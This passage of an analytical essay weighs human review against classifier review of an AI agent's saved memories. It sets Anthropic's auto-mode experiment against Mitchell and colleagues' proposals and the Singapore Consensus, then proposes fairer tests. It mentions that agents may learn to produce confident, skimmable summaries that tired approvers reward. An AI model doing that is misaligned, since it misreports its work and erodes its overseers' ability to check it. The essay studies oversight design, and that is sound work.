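Mitchell and colleagues blame the systems people have to supervise. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them a fast, dense stream of information and few ways to make sense of it. On this view, the 13.6% figure reflects the poor way people were asked as much as the people themselves.

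They propose changes to both the software and the job. A reviewer could write down her own judgement before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what her approval assumes. She would take enforced breaks and wouldn't benefit from a quick approval. They also accept automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so the dispute is mainly about whether a model should decide the cases that do require it.

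Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument is the irony of automation, that people lose the skills they need to oversee a task when they stop doing it themselves. They suggest that people regularly do the task without AI to keep those skills. Anthropic relies on people to review the most serious changes, but someone who leaves all the others to a classifier gets little practice at reviewing.

They also warn that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and agents will produce more of them.

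This is a position paper, though, and some of its proposals are new and untested. It calls for research to evaluate them. It also acknowledges that monitoring how reviewers work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people may dislike tools that make them rely less on AI.

The Singapore Consensus takes a position between the two. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain" and that as agents take on longer tasks, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They propose that people instead decide at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and use batch review and help from AI for the rest. Agents that prove reliable would be given more freedom.

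For memories, this would let the company keep a person in charge of shared procedures while an agent with a good record saved ordinary facts by itself. The company should base that record on audits, not past approvals. The main report also warns that people may struggle to verify that AI systems are supervising other AI systems effectively, a concern that applies to auto mode as well.

More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to the Consensus. Their agreement carries some weight, but they didn't run a test. Some of the evidence for the strain also comes from Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents.

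Anthropic's experiment can't settle the dispute because it compared a classifier with ordinary prompts, not with people who had better tools. A fairer experiment would give the same memories, of known quality, to a model alone, to people with the tools that Mitchell and colleagues propose, and to both together. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the tools should close most of the gap between people and the model, whereas Anthropic's position implies that people would still fall well behind, especially late in a session.

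The most useful result would be the share of the model's misses that people catch. In Anthropic's experiment, it was 5% (6 of 116). If a model misses 17% of bad memories, a reviewer who catches 5% of those raises the total caught from 83% to about 84%, which hardly justifies the reviewer's time. Catching half of them would raise the total to 91.5%. At that miss rate, researchers would need about 590 bad memories to collect 100 misses.

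Testing the claim about lost skills would take longer. A company could randomly assign some reviewers to see all proposed memories and others to see only those that a model escalates. After three months, both groups would judge the same difficult cases without help. If the second group did clearly worse, auto mode would have made reviewers less able to make the high-stakes decisions that Anthropic advises leaving to people.
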